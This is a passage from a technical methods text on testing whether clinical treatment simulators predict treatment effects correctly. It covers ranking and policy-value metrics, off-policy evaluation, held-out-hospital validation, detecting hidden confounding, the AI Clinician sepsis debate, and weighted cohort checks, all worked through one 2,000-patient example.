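C = P(*b*₁ > *b*₂ given *B*₁ > *B*₂) + ½ P(*b*₁ = *b*₂ given *B*₁ > *B*₂)

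Guessing scores 0.5. In the 2,000-patient example, with pairs matched on severity, a simulator that is exactly right about deaths scores only 0.54, because luck decides most of the outcomes within a pair. Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination*, constructed a case in which the best possible predictor scores 0.491, below guessing. They also found that matching patients on predicted benefit instead of their characteristics usually changed the score by less than 0.05, but sometimes by as much as 0.25. Imperfect matches probably pull the score towards 0.5, according to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022). Censoring also distorts the version for survival times that *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* describes, because a pair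 counts as 0 if the patient with the shorter follow-up is censored, even if the treatment made a difference.

*Rank-weighted average treatment effects* avoid matched pairs. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, rank patients by predicted benefit and compare the top fraction *u* with everyone:

T(*u*) = average effect in the top fraction *u* − average effect in all patients

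RATE = ∫₀¹ α(*u*) T(*u*) d*u*

The weight α(*u*) determines which part of the ranking matters most. A weight of 1 emphasizes the patients at the very top, and a weight of *u* emphasizes both ends equally. In the example, a correct simulator puts the severe patients in the top half, so T(0.5) = 10 − 6 = 4 deaths prevented per 100. The method can handle censored survival times. But a correct simulator scores zero if everyone benefits equally, and a simulator that exaggerates every benefit tenfold scores the same as a correct one.

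*Policy value* is the average outcome if clinicians followed the simulator's advice:

V = sum over patient types of (share of patients) × (average outcome under the advised treatment)

The table compares three simulators that predict deaths correctly but predict different numbers of bleeds. The true number of bleeds is always 3. The policy value is a loss, equal to deaths plus half the bleeds the drug causes.

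| | Predicts 3 bleeds (correct) | Predicts 1 bleed | Predicts 5 bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error in net benefit, per 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concordance for benefit, scored on deaths | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Top half against everyone, T(0.5), per 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advice | Treat everyone | Treat everyone | Treat severe patients only |
| Policy value (loss per 100 patients) | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.75 |

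Both ranking measures miss the bleeding error because it shifts every patient's net benefit by the same amount. Calibration detects it but gives the same score to the error that changes the advice and the one that doesn't. Only policy value distinguishes the two errors, and the difference of 0.25 per 100 is equivalent to 5 deaths among the 2,000 patients.

Policy value can miss errors in the size of the predicted benefit. A simulator that predicted five times the real benefit for patients with severe disease would score perfectly, because it would still recommend the right treatment. This is a problem if clinicians and patients weigh the predicted numbers themselves, so a tester needs to measure calibration as well as policy value.

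The measures belong in the registered plan too, because the choice of measure can change which method looks best. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods for estimating treatment effects. On partly simulated data, the method with the smallest error in individual effects averaged 13th when methods were ranked by the benefit among the top 20% of patients.

### Estimating policy value from past records

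Clinicians did not follow the simulator's advice in past records, so its policy value requires *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the results of one way of treating patients from data on another. The basic method, importance sampling, keeps the patients whose real treatment happened to match the advice and gives each a weight:

*w* = product over decisions of (probability of the treatment under the advice) / (probability of the treatment under the clinicians)

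The weighted average of the retained patients' outcomes estimates the policy value. To evaluate "treat everyone" in the example, the analyst keeps the 800 treated severe patients with a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and the 200 treated mild patients with a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. Their 320 and 16 deaths then count as 400 and 80, which gives the correct death rate of 24%.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The *effective sample size*, (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²), is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. For a single decision, it is 640 out of 2,000 here. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that with a series of decisions, and advice that always names one treatment, a patient counts only if every treatment they received matched the advice. If clinicians agree with the advice 80%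 of the time and decide every four hours, only 1.8% of patients, or 36 of 2,000, match at every decision for three days.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a system that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They estimated that it improved on clinicians by 0.214 on their outcome scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Their estimator combines weighted outcomes with a fitted model's predictions. They note that weights multiplied over a whole stay can become concentrated on a few patients. When that happens, this kind of estimate depends mostly on the fitted model.

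Small samples can also make bad advice look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives the example of a policy of never treating critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so those who died after treatment get weights near zero, and the policy appears to have few deaths.

A developer can keep more of the sample by having the system give advice only where clinicians differ. With this restriction, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 out of 1,000. The drawback is that the system gives no advice in the remaining situations.

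None of this corrects for unmeasured confounding. If the example's records don't include severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight, and the estimate for "treat nobody" is again the misleading 18%.

Running the advice inside a simulator avoids the weights, but the result can depend on how the simulator fills gaps in the records. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark built from intensive-care records, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. The records contain enough cases for only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations, and a rule fills in the others. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, evaluated a policy that picks treatments at random. On a scale where 1 means that everyone survives, the policy's value is 0.78, the same as the clinicians', if rare treatments work like the average of the common ones, and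 0.01 if rare treatments always kill. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting the two values as an interval. Unless they assumed that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, they could settle only 6.6% of the comparisons that involved such treatments.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. In the example, one such baseline, "treat everyone", beats the simulator that predicts 5 bleeds.

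### What no data can test

Randomized data can test a simulation's predicted distribution of outcomes under each treatment, and so its predicted average effect in all patients or in a subgroup. Ordinary patient records can do this only if there is no unmeasured confounding. Neither can show whether a particular patient would have fared better on the other treatment. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) attributes this limit to the unobservable relationship between each patient's outcomes under the two treatments.

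A simulator will nevertheless produce an answer, which can depend on how its programmer handled random numbers. Suppose each simulated severe patient gets one random number for both treatments and dies if it falls below the risk of death, which is 40% with the drug and 50% without. The drug then saves 10% of patients and harms nobody. If the program instead draws a separate number for each treatment, 20% die with the drug but survive without it (0.4 × 0.5), and 30% survive with the drug but die without it (0.6 × 0.5).

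Qi and Xiong show that matching intermediate results does not remove the ambiguity. In their example, patients on either of two regimens pass through one of three equally likely health states, and half of those in each state then have a bad outcome. Two simulators can both reproduce these proportions but differ in the fraction of patients whom switching regimens would harm. In one, each patient would have the same outcome in all three states, so switching harms nobody. In the other, switching always moves a patient to a different state and no patient would have the same outcome in all three, so switching harms a third of patients.

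The maximum is one third only if we assume that chance acts independently at the two stages and that a patient in a given state responds the same way under both regimens. Without these assumptions, the maximum is one half. Observational data generally can't show how far either assumption fails.

The two death rates alone still limit the fraction harmed. If *r*₁ is the risk with the drug and *r*₀ the risk without it, then:

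max(0, *r*₁ − *r*₀) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(*r*₁, 1 − *r*₀)

For severe patients this gives 0 to 40%, and for mild patients 0 to 8%.

Choosing the treatment with the better average outcome does not require this fraction, because the net benefits of 8.5 and 0.5 depend only on the rates of death and bleeding. The fraction matters to people who consider a death caused by the drug worse than one it fails to prevent, but the data determine only the range. Farzi and colleagues would therefore have a tester register claims about averages separately from claims about individuals, and return "indeterminate" for an individual claim unless the extra assumptions it needs are defensible.

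## Testing on hospitals left out of the training data

Records from the hospitals that supplied the training data reflect prescribing habits the simulator has already learned. A held-out hospital, whose data was not used to build the simulator, may have different habits. Developers who test at held-out hospitals usually report how well the simulator forecasts outcomes there, but testing interventional validity requires comparing the predicted treatment effect with a reference estimate from the hospital's own records.

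### Holding out each hospital in turn

1. Set aside every record from one hospital.
2. Refit everything on the other hospitals. This includes the steps that prepare the input, such as the rules for filling in missing values, the scaling of laboratory results and the list of codes the model recognizes.
3. Freeze the simulator and run both treatment strategies for every eligible patient at the held-out hospital.
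4. Calculate the reference estimate from that hospital's records, adjusting for recorded differences between treated and untreated patients.
5. Subtract the reference estimate from the predicted effect to get the error, *e*ₕ, and calculate its standard error, *s*ₕ.
6. Return the hospital to the pool and set aside the next one.

The errors will differ between hospitals, partly by chance and partly because the simulator suits some hospitals better than others. A random-effects model separates these two sources of variation:

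*e*ₕ = μ + *u*ₕ + chance error

Here μ is the average error across hospitals, and *u*ₕ is the amount by which hospital *h* truly departs from it. The standard deviation of *u*ₕ is τ. Each hospital gets a weight of 1 / (*s*ₕ² + τ²) in the estimate of μ. For *k* hospitals, the range expected at a new one is:

estimated μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated μ, and *t* comes from the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom.

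Suppose that 20 hospitals have 2,000 patients each, so the error measured at each hospital has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The average error is 0.5 points and τ is 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from −0.8 to 1.8, which is inside a 2-point margin, but the 95% range for the error at a new hospital runs from −3.9 to 4.9. A hospital considering the simulator needs the wider range, because it shows how large the error could be at a single hospital.

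*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) also held out 20 whole hospitals, with 626 stays in total, and gave each hospital equal weight so that a few large ones would not dominate the result. Random-effects weights have a similar effect when τ is large compared with the standard errors.

Each round produces a slightly different simulator, so the pooled error measures the method of building simulators rather than any single simulator. To test the version that clinicians would use, the developer needs additional hospitals that were not used in any round. The rounds also share most of their training data, so their errors are not fully independent, and the range calculated from them can be too narrow.

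### Leaks that spoil the test

A patient who transfers from one hospital to another has records at both, and the first hospital's records may show how the second stay ended. The tester should link records across hospitals and remove from the training data any patient who was also treated at a left-out hospital.

A network can also learn to recognize a hospital from its local codes or labels and predict that hospital's usual death rate. The developers of the AI Clinician, a sepsis model discussed below, found more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in one multi-hospital database. Hospitals in the same chain may share labels, so the tester should hold out the whole chain. Some models include an explicit adjustment for each hospital. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* tested one such model and had to drop the adjustment at the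 held-out hospitals, because estimating it requires data from those hospitals.

Developers most easily overlook leakage from tuning. A developer who tries 30 versions and keeps the one with the smallest error at the held-out hospital has used that hospital for training. Developers need to make all such choices using only the other hospitals' data. Researchers may also reuse training patients when there are too few events without them. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) included training patients in its simulation assessment for this reason, although it altered their records first.

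### Why differences in practice matter more than the number of hospitals

In a hypothetical group of 20 hospitals that all match the 2,000-patient example, each hospital gives the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and none records severity. A simulator trained on 19 of them predicts a 33.6% risk of death with the drug and 18.0% without it. The twentieth hospital's records show exactly those death rates. The reference estimate cannot adjust for severity either, so it matches the simulator's result of 15.6 extra deaths per 100 patients with the drug. The same happens whichever hospital the tester holds out, so the simulator passes all 20 tests even though the drug actually prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients.

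If the held-out hospital instead gives the drug to half of its severe patients and half of its mild patients, the treated and untreated patients are equally ill. A direct comparison is then correct, and it shows that 24% die with the drug and 30% without it. The simulator still predicts 33.6% with the drug and 18.0% without it, so its predicted effect is wrong by 21.6 percentage points. The table adds two hospitals in between, and all four have 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients.

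| Share given the drug (severe / mild) | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Apparent effect, points | Simulator's apparent error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 33.6% | 18.0% | +15.6 | 0 |
| 70% / 30% | 30.4% | 22.0% | +8.4 | 7.2 |
| 60% / 40% | 27.2% | 26.0% | +1.2 | 14.4 |
| 50% / 50% | 24.0% | 30.0% | −6.0 | 21.6 |

The reference estimate is also wrong at the two middle hospitals, since the drug appears harmful there too, but the disagreement still shows that there is a problem. One hospital like that in the bottom row is enough to reject the simulator, while even a hundred more like the one in the top row would add nothing to the test. A tester should therefore hold out the hospitals whose prescribing differs most from that of the training hospitals.

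A difference in how common the hidden factor is can also help. In a hospital that follows the 80/20 pattern but has 1,500 severe and 500 mild patients, 37.5% die with the drug and 27.1% without it, so the apparent effect is 10.4 points instead of 15.6.

Some trials create differences in practice on purpose. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares two rules for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The trial randomly assigns which rule each hospital follows in each period. One rule recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a low threshold, and the other recommends it when the dose is four times as high. Records from these hospitals would make a much stronger test than records from 13 hospitals that share a protocol.

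### Finding out why hospitals disagree

When results differ between hospitals, chance is the first explanation to check. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of vasopressors, adding epinephrine appeared to lower the death rate by 9.7 percentage points in MIMIC-IV, which comes from one Boston hospital. In eICU, a multi-hospital archive, it appeared to raise the rate by 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the effect did not replicate. But only 71 of the 568 eICU patients received epinephrine, and the confidence interval for the eICU estimate, from −26.1 to 28.4 percentage points, is too wide to establish whether the effect differs between the two archives.

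If chance is unlikely to explain the error at the held-out hospital, a difference in patients may be the cause. The tester can check this by reweighting the held-out patients so that their recorded characteristics match those of the training patients. If the error then shrinks, the simulator is probably wrong about a kind of patient who is more common at that hospital.

Differences in how hospitals record care can look like differences in their patients. Zhang and colleagues report that, among patients on norepinephrine alone, 88.4% were on a ventilator in MIMIC-IV and 25.3% in eICU, but they warn that eICU recorded ventilation less completely. A simulator that treats a missing entry as "no ventilator" would therefore represent many very sick patients as healthier than they were. To check for this, the tester can delete the same kinds of entries from a training hospital's records and see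 whether a similar error appears.

To compare how hospitals prescribe the drug, the tester fits the same model at each one to estimate how a patient's chance of getting it changes with factors such as age and blood pressure. If the simulator's error grows as a hospital's prescribing differs more from prescribing in the training data, as in the table, confounding is a likely cause.

The treatment may also work better in some hospitals, for example because staff adjust the dose more often. Ordinary records are rarely enough to tell this apart from hidden confounding, because either can cause an error that remains after all the other checks. A randomized comparison at those hospitals would distinguish the two.

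### Using disagreement to detect hidden confounding

The simplest statistical check is whether patients with the same record and the same treatment fare equally well at every hospital. They do not in the table, where the death rate among treated patients ranges from 24.0% to 33.6%. But better nursing at some hospitals could produce such a difference without any confounding.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, devised a test that allows for differences of this kind. They assume that the way hospitals choose treatments varies independently of the way their patients respond. They then consider two patients, *i* and *j*, at the same hospital. If *X* is a patient's record, *T* the treatment and *Y* the outcome, then without hidden confounding:

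*Y*ᵢ is independent of *T*ⱼ, given *T*ᵢ, *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ

Once we know patient *i*'s own treatment and both patients' records, knowing which treatment patient *j* received should not help us predict patient *i*'s outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, this independence fails exactly when there is hidden confounding.

For example, the original hospital treats 50% of its patients, while a second hospital gives the drug to 95% of severe patients and 55% of mild ones, or 75% overall. The second hospital treats many more mild cases, so 28.3% of its treated patients die, compared with 33.6% at the first. If patients *i* and *j* are at the same hospital but we don't know which one, learning that *j* got the drug makes the second hospital more likely. That lowers the expected risk for *i* if *i* was also treated. If the records include severity, *j*'s treatment no longer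 changes the expected risk for *i*, because a severe patient on the drug has a 40% risk of death at either hospital.

Each pair of patients supplies only one data point for its hospital, so the number of hospitals limits the test. Karlsson and Krijthe repeat the test with new pairs and combine the results. In experiments based on American twin births, with states in place of hospitals, they detected confounding more often when it caused a larger bias. Confounding became harder to detect as they adjusted for more recorded factors.

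Karlsson and Krijthe's later method, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), fits two models at each hospital, one for the choice of treatment and one for the outcome. It then measures whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across hospitals. It estimates how much covariation chance alone would produce by repeatedly resampling the patients and shuffling the treatment coefficients between hospitals. In simulations, adding hospitals improved detection faster than adding patients at each one. The simulated hospitals differed in practice, unlike the 20 identical hospitals in the earlier example, so the two results are consistent. The simple check for equal outcomes worked best when there were few hospitals, but it gave false alarms when the hospitals affected outcomes.

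Both of Karlsson and Krijthe's methods can give false alarms too. Well-staffed hospitals might start vasopressors earlier and also save more patients by other means, which breaks the assumption that practice and response vary independently. In the later method, a poorly chosen form for either model also causes false alarms. With few hospitals, either method can miss real confounding. Both would miss it in the table's four hospitals, however many patients each had, because each hospital treats half its patients and so the treatment rate doesn't indicate which patients get the drug. Comparing the apparent effects directly would reveal the problem.

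If any of these tests finds a problem, that problem applies to the records as well as the simulator. The reference estimates may then contain the same error as the predictions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the predictions are correct.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) reports the best-known test of a treatment model at outside hospitals. The model's developers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. They then used 13,666 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital to estimate how patients moved between states under 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They used this simple simulator to find the treatments with the best predicted survival. They built 500 versions, chose the best using another 3,417 admissions from the same hospital, and tested its advice on 79,073 admissions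 at 128 other hospitals.

The developers estimated the policy value of the system's advice at 84.5 and that of the clinicians' actual treatment at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100 where higher values mean better survival. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the advice. The developers concluded that the system's choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than clinicians' choices.

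Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the clinicians on the Boston data. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the estimate for this policy used only patients who had received no drugs, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this problem, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Their explanation accounts for the no-drug result, but the same scoring method produced the AI Clinician's own estimate.

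The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is also weak evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write, examined a similar system built from the same Boston archive. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's advice, but the same pattern appeared for random advice and for advice never to treat. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will produce this pattern. Testing on 128 new hospitals does not fix this if clinicians there also give sicker patients larger doses. Only 25 of the study's 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment throughout.

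The results for fluids differed between the two databases. Jeter and colleagues noted that in Boston, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less than the system advised, while in the second database it hardly changed. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was much smaller and that the averages could hide large errors, since too much fluid at one time cancelled out too little at another. They added that trials had not established whether restricting fluid was harmful. The published curves combined data from the 128 hospitals, so readers could not see whether the result depended on local practice.

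Jeter and colleagues also objected that about half of the patients in the second database had been excluded because of missing data. Komorowski and colleagues answered that many hospitals did not record infusion pump rates, and that they had set their rules for excluding hospitals in advance. Excluding hospitals this way is a reasonable way to avoid bad data, but it limits the findings to hospitals with good records.

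Jeter and colleagues had asked for evidence that the simulator fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues reported that 22.47% of patients died in 2.5 million simulated stays under clinicians' usual treatment, compared with 22.5% in reality. This is a factual prediction, and the simulator without severity would also make it correctly. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients.

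### Multi-hospital tests in 2025 and 2026

Most multi-hospital tests from these two years report only forecasting accuracy. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. Its model ranked patients' risks well at all of them, with an average score of 0.938 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The held-out test in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* also measured errors in predicted outcomes. The simulations in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* changed patients' records but not their treatments, because of unresolved problems with the method. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) points out that a model can predict outcomes in a held-out treatment group by learning what is typical for the disease, without learning anything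 about the drug.

OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, came closer to testing the effect of a decision. Its developers trained a model to recommend the timing, tested it on three outside datasets, and projected that following its advice would reduce the odds of death by 19%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praised the outside testing but noted that the data lacked important influences on both treatment and survival, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors controlled the source of infection. An unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin and death by a ratio of only 1.46 could explain the whole benefit. If all the datasets lack the same factor, agreement between them does not rule out this explanation.

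Researchers can avoid this weakness by using randomized patients as the outside group. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) trained models on one of two large stroke trials and tested them on the other, in both directions. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026) used ordinary records from several centres to predict the effect of removing a clot from a blocked brain artery. Its model predicted that the procedure would raise the share of patients with a good outcome by 10.8 percentage points in a randomized trial called MR CLEAN. The increase measured in the trial was 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 21.9. The model predicted the right direction, but given that interval, its estimate could be anywhere from 11.1 points too low to 5.7 too high.

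## Comparing predictions with matched and reweighted cohorts

A test at a held-out hospital needs a reference estimate that adjusts for differences between treated and untreated patients. Analysts usually get this estimate by matching or reweighting patients. A matched cohort consists of treated and untreated patients whose recorded characteristics are alike. A reweighted cohort keeps every patient but counts some more heavily than others, so that the two treatment groups have the same mix of characteristics. Both methods can correct only for factors in the records.

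### Building a matched cohort

The target trial protocol has already settled who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which strategies to compare. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Choose the confounders to adjust for, using only values from before time zero. Blood pressure an hour after a vasopressor does not belong on the list, because adjusting for it would remove part of the drug's effect.
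2. Estimate each patient's *propensity score*, the probability of receiving the treatment given those factors. In the 2,000-patient example it is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones.
3. Match each treated patient with an untreated one who has nearly the same score. If nobody's score is within a set distance, called the caliper, leave the treated patient out.
4. Check the balance. For each factor, divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. Analysts usually want this *standardized difference* to be below 0.1. For severity in the example, it is 1.5 before matching and 0 afterwards. If a factor is still unbalanced, change the propensity model without looking at outcomes.
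5. Calculate the difference in outcome between the treated patients and their matches.
6. Run the simulator under both strategies on the patients whom that estimate describes.
7. Subtract one effect from the other and calculate the uncertainty of the result.

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team matched patients on more than 100 characteristics with a caliper of 1%. For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the unadjusted claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.57, which suggests a very large benefit. Matching moved the ratio to 0.82, close to the trial's 0.87.

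The uncertainty in a matched estimate is easy to underestimate when the same patients are used as matches more than once. In the example, 800 severe patients took the drug and only 200 did not, so each untreated severe patient is matched to four treated ones. The standard error is then about 3.2 percentage points, but a formula that counts the 1,000 matches as 1,000 different people gives about 2.

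The simulated effect has some error because the tester simulates a limited number of courses per patient. Both effects come from the same patients, so their errors are correlated. With weighting, the tester can account for both problems by resampling the patients many times, repeating every step and recording the difference between the two effects each time. Ordinary resampling is unreliable when matching reuses patients, so a matched analysis needs a standard error formula that accounts for the reuse.

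With a standard error of 3.2 points, the 95% interval would extend about 6 points on either side of zero even if the simulator were perfect, so a test with a 2-point margin is inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 20,000 patients in the same proportions.

### Scoring the simulator on the same patients

Matching and weighting can give different answers from the same records, and both can be correct. If the analyst finds a match for every treated patient, the estimate applies to the patients who took the drug, most of whom had severe disease. If the analyst instead weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received, the estimate applies to all patients, treated and untreated.

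| Group | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the drug (matching) | 33.6% | 42.0% | −8.4 |
| All patients (weighting) | 24.0% | 30.0% | −6.0 |
| Patients who did not take it | 14.4% | 18.0% | −3.6 |

A correct simulator predicts an average reduction of 6 points across all 2,000 patients. If the tester compares that with the matched estimate of 8.4, the simulator appears to be wrong by 2.4 points and fails under a 2-point margin. The simulator predicts an average reduction of exactly 8.4 points across the 1,000 patients who took the drug.

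The group is harder to describe when the analyst uses each untreated patient only once. That leaves 400 pairs in the example, because 600 of the treated severe patients have no match. The estimate is again 6 points, but only because the remaining pairs happen to be half severe and half mild. *Personalized physiotherapy effect modeling with continuous causal machine learning* had a similar problem. Its matched patients had much less disability than the patients in its training data, and the paper warns that its measured errors may not apply to more impaired people.

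Now suppose nobody recorded severity. Every patient then has a propensity score of 0.5, and the recorded factors can balance perfectly. The matched cohort still shows the same false harm as a simulator trained on such records, so the simulator passes, as it did at the 20 identical hospitals.

The same simulator fails the test if the hospital did record severity, because matching or weighting on severity shows the drug's real benefit. The test data can include confounders that aren't among the simulator's inputs, so a tester should look for the hospital with the most detailed records.

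### Checking the risks under each treatment

A simulator that overstates the risk by 10 percentage points both with and without the drug still gets the drug's effect right. To catch this error, the tester has to check the predicted risk under each treatment as well as the difference between them. Few developers have done so. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) found 13 papers on models that predict outcomes under a chosen treatment, and described methods for validating such models as "still in their infancy". *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) reports that none of the 13 assessed how accurately the models predicted risk under each treatment.

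The subset approach, as Keogh and van Geloven call it, compares the risks predicted with the drug to the outcomes of the patients who took it. This check can reject a correct simulator. In one example, a simulator receives no patient information and correctly predicts that 24% would die if everyone took the drug and 30% if nobody did. Yet 33.6% of the patients who took it died, which is 1.4 times the prediction, and 18.0% of those who did not take it died, which is 0.6 times the prediction.

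Keogh and van Geloven instead use the censoring and weighting steps of clone-censor-weight to construct a cohort that represents all patients as if they had followed the strategy. The tester then uses this cohort to score predictions for individual patients. For the strategy "never start the drug", each patient's follow-up ends when they start it. The tester estimates the weights of those who remain from the test data, not the training data. The weight at time *t* is:

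*w*(*t*) = product over visits *k* up to *t* of 1 / P(patient follows the strategy at visit *k*, given that they have followed it so far and given their recorded history)

A patient whose probabilities at three visits were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a weight of 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. The weighted cohort gives three measures:

- The *observed/expected ratio* measures calibration. It is the proportion of patients who have the event by a chosen time, divided by the average predicted risk, and should be 1 both overall and in each of ten groups sorted by predicted risk.
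- *Concordance* is the probability that, of two patients, the one who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of the two patients' weights at the time of that event.
- The *Brier score* is the weighted average of (outcome − predicted risk)², where the outcome is 1 for patients who had the event and 0 for the rest. The scaled version is 1 − (Brier score / Brier score from predicting the average risk for everyone), so a perfect forecast scores 100%.

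For concordance and the Brier score, the weights also account for patients who left the study for other reasons.

Weighting can change concordance even when the simulator is correct. In the 2,000-patient example, a correct simulator that uses severity as an input has a concordance of 0.61 among patients who took the drug, most of whom have the same predicted risk. Weighting these patients to represent all 2,000 raises its concordance to 0.72.

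### Simulations and a test on liver transplants

Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients. Because they controlled how the data were generated, they could also simulate what would have happened if everyone had followed each strategy, and compare the method's results with those correct answers.

In the first scenario, the model was correct. The weighted measures showed this, but the subset approach wrongly indicated poor calibration under the "never treated" strategy and rated the model as worse than predicting the average. In the second, the underlying risk was higher in the development data than in the test data, so the model's predictions were too high. The weighted measures detected this, but the subset approach gave the model a positive scaled Brier score under "never treated" when the true score was negative. In the third, the model used an inaccurate measurement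 of one predictor, which made its predictions too extreme, and the weighted measures detected this too.

Three further scenarios each violated one of the method's assumptions. The weighted measures were then biased too, especially the calibration measures, but they were still less biased than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Keogh and van Geloven then applied the method to 43,190 people who had joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the three-year risk of dying or leaving the list because of worsening health, either with a transplant now or with no transplant at all.

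| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The average predicted risks are close to the observed risks. If both columns describe the same mix of candidates, the predicted benefit of 42.4 points compares with an observed benefit of about 40.8. But with a concordance of 0.561, the model ranks patients' risks after a transplant only slightly better than guessing. A ranking of candidates by predicted benefit would therefore depend mostly on their risk without a transplant.

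The test patients were a random 30% of the same registry, so the result does not show how the models would perform elsewhere. If surgeons choose candidates for reasons the registry does not record, the same bias could affect both the models and the test.

The choice of method can also determine which of two models looks better. *ipeval* (van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven) presents software for these checks and a simulated example in which treatment lowers risk. One model ignores a confounder and wrongly predicts that treatment raises risk, while the other adjusts for the confounder. The wrong model scores better in ordinary validation, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.739. After weighting, its observed/expected ratio is 1.25 without treatment and 0.806 with it, compared with 1.01 and 0.967 for the adjusted model. The first version of the software handled only single treatment decisions,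 but van Egeraat and colleagues have since added support for series of decisions.

### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting gives the wrong answer if the model of treatment choice is wrong. The analyst can instead model the outcome, by predicting the risk for patients who received the treatment and averaging those predictions over everyone. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, combine the two approaches. Their estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it is correct if either model is. For the risk of death if everyone gets treatment *a*, the formula is:

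risk = average over all patients of [*m*(*X*) + *I* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / *e*(*X*)]

Here *X* is the patient's recorded characteristics, *m*(*X*) is the risk from the outcome model and *e*(*X*) is the probability of receiving *a*. *Y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and *I* is 1 if the patient received *a* and 0 otherwise. To estimate a simulator's squared error, Boyer and colleagues replace *Y* with the squared error and *m* with a model of that error.

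Suppose the outcome model in the 2,000-patient example ignores severity and gives everyone on the drug a 33.6% risk, but the treatment model is correct. Among treated patients, the actual risk is 6.4 points higher than this for severe patients and 25.6 points lower for mild ones. Weighting these differences by 1.25 and 5 lowers the estimate by 9.6 points, to the correct 24%. If the treatment model also ignores severity, the differences cancel and the estimate stays at 33.6%. A doubly robust method therefore cannot correct for a confounder missing from the records, because neither model can include it.

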